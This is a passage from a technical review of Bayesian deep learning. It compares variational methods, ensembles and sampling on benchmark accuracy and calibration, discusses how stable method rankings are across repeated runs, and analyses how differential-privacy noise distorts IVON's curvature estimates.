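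On CIFAR-10, Kobialka and colleagues used a small residual network with 76,106 weights. The variational method reached 71.3% accuracy with an NLL of 0.84, the ensemble of ten reached 82.2% with an NLL of 0.53, and sampling from ten starting points reached 82.7% with an NLL of 0.51. Sampling took 14.4 minutes and the variational method took 15.8. The result shows how badly a basic variational method can do, but we can infer little from it about IVON, which was clearly better than Bayes by Backprop in the 2024 image experiments.

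Exploring one region thoroughly can also work better than visiting many. On the ionosphere dataset, which has only 351 examples, a single sampling run had an NLL of 0.15, while an ensemble of 8,000 ordinary networks had 0.29. The sampling run was also more accurate, at 94.4% against 91.5%, but that difference is only about two of the 71 test examples. On the airfoil data, ten sampling runs took about as long as training 125 ordinary networks and had about half the error, 0.14 against 0.29.

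These results qualify the single-region explanation, because describing only one region is not the variational method's only limitation. A sampler can also keep the correlations between weights that a diagonal Gaussian discards, and it can travel further from its starting point. The advantage of sampling over ensembles was large in these tiny networks but almost disappeared in the tabular networks with millions of weights. Sommer and Rügamer, who helped develop MILE, also took part in this study.

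### Rankings that survive repetition

The best-scoring method on a small benchmark can change with the training data or random seed. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured this on one synthetic and four real regression datasets by training six methods on 50 random subsets of each size, from 30 to 500 examples. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a predicted distribution lies from the observed value, so lower is better.

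On the synthetic data with 50 training examples, Bayes by Backprop averaged 0.202 and deep ensembles 0.206, with standard deviations of about 0.016 between runs. If each method were run once, independently, Bayes by Backprop would score better only about 57% of the time. With 500 examples, the averages were 0.162 and 0.170 and the results varied much less between runs, so Bayes by Backprop would score better about 89% of the time.

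Repeating an experiment on the same dataset doesn't show that its ranking of methods holds for other datasets or other numbers of examples. On the energy data, MC dropout was almost certainly better than ensembles with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. Bayes by Backprop beat MC dropout on the concrete data with 100 or more examples, but lost to it on the synthetic data.

*A Tale of Two Variances*, another April 2026 study by the same team, extended the training sets to 2,000 examples and found that more data can temporarily make scores less repeatable. For ordinary networks and deep ensembles, the variation between runs peaked at intermediate training-set sizes on several real datasets. At the peak on Seoul Bike, a single score for an ordinary network had a 5.9% chance of falling within 10% of the average over repeated runs. Bayes by Backprop's scores usually became steadily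 more repeatable with more data, but on a protein dataset they varied greatly at 20 and 200 examples.

The difference may not be due to weight noise. The ordinary networks and ensembles had an extra output that learned to predict the size of their errors, and changing the loss for that output greatly reduced the peaks. A score can also be repeatable without being good.

By these standards, some of the rankings above are much better supported than others. Kobialka and colleagues used three splits of each UCI dataset. On the energy data, the variational method had an error of 0.126 and the ensemble 0.050, a gap of more than ten standard deviations. On the airfoil data, the variational method was also worse, at 0.276 against 0.269, but this gap is smaller than the variation between splits. Most differences in accuracy on PovertyMap, in the WILDS benchmark, were also within the error margins.

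In the tabular comparison, the ensembles' gains appear at every network size and both context lengths. IVON's gains at 1,000 rows were statistically significant, but the test accounted for variation between datasets, not between training runs. A gain of 0.2% might therefore change with another run. Neither study of repeatability tested IVON or classification, so neither provides an error margin for this result.

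### Training under privacy noise

A single learned distribution has an advantage over an ensemble when training must protect privacy. Differential privacy limits how much changing one training example can affect the outcome of training. The usual method caps the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the batch average. Training five networks on the same data incurs a privacy loss five times, while drawing extra networks from a finished posterior adds none, because it doesn't use the training data again.

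However, the privacy noise interferes with IVON's curvature estimate, which multiplies the gradient by ε/σ and so magnifies the noise when σ is small. With a gradient cap of 10, a noise multiplier of 1 and a batch of 256, the privacy noise has a standard deviation of 0.039. For a weight with σ = 0.006 and a true curvature of 0.5, this adds an error of about 6.5 to each estimate, thirteen times the true value.

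In *DP-IVON-GRADSQ*, Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues (July 2026) replaced the estimate with the squared private gradient minus the known variance of the privacy noise, setting negative results to zero. They compared this version with private forms of SGD and Adam on CIFAR-10, using accuracy, NLL and ECE. They report that it is competitive under weak to moderate privacy but deteriorates under strong privacy.

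The correction leaves some of the privacy noise in place. For a weight whose true gradient is zero, discarding the negative results leaves an average of 0.48 times the noise variance, which the method then multiplies by the effective sample size. With a sample size of 50,000 and the settings above, this pushes h towards 37 and σ towards 0.0007. Ten times as much privacy noise would make σ ten times smaller. Strong privacy could therefore make the sampled networks nearly identical, so averaging them would have little effect on calibration. Strong privacy would also shrink the steps that update the means, which may explain why the method deteriorates.

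According to Jamoussi and colleagues, earlier private variational methods based on Bayes by Backprop are slower than private sampling and can be less well calibrated.
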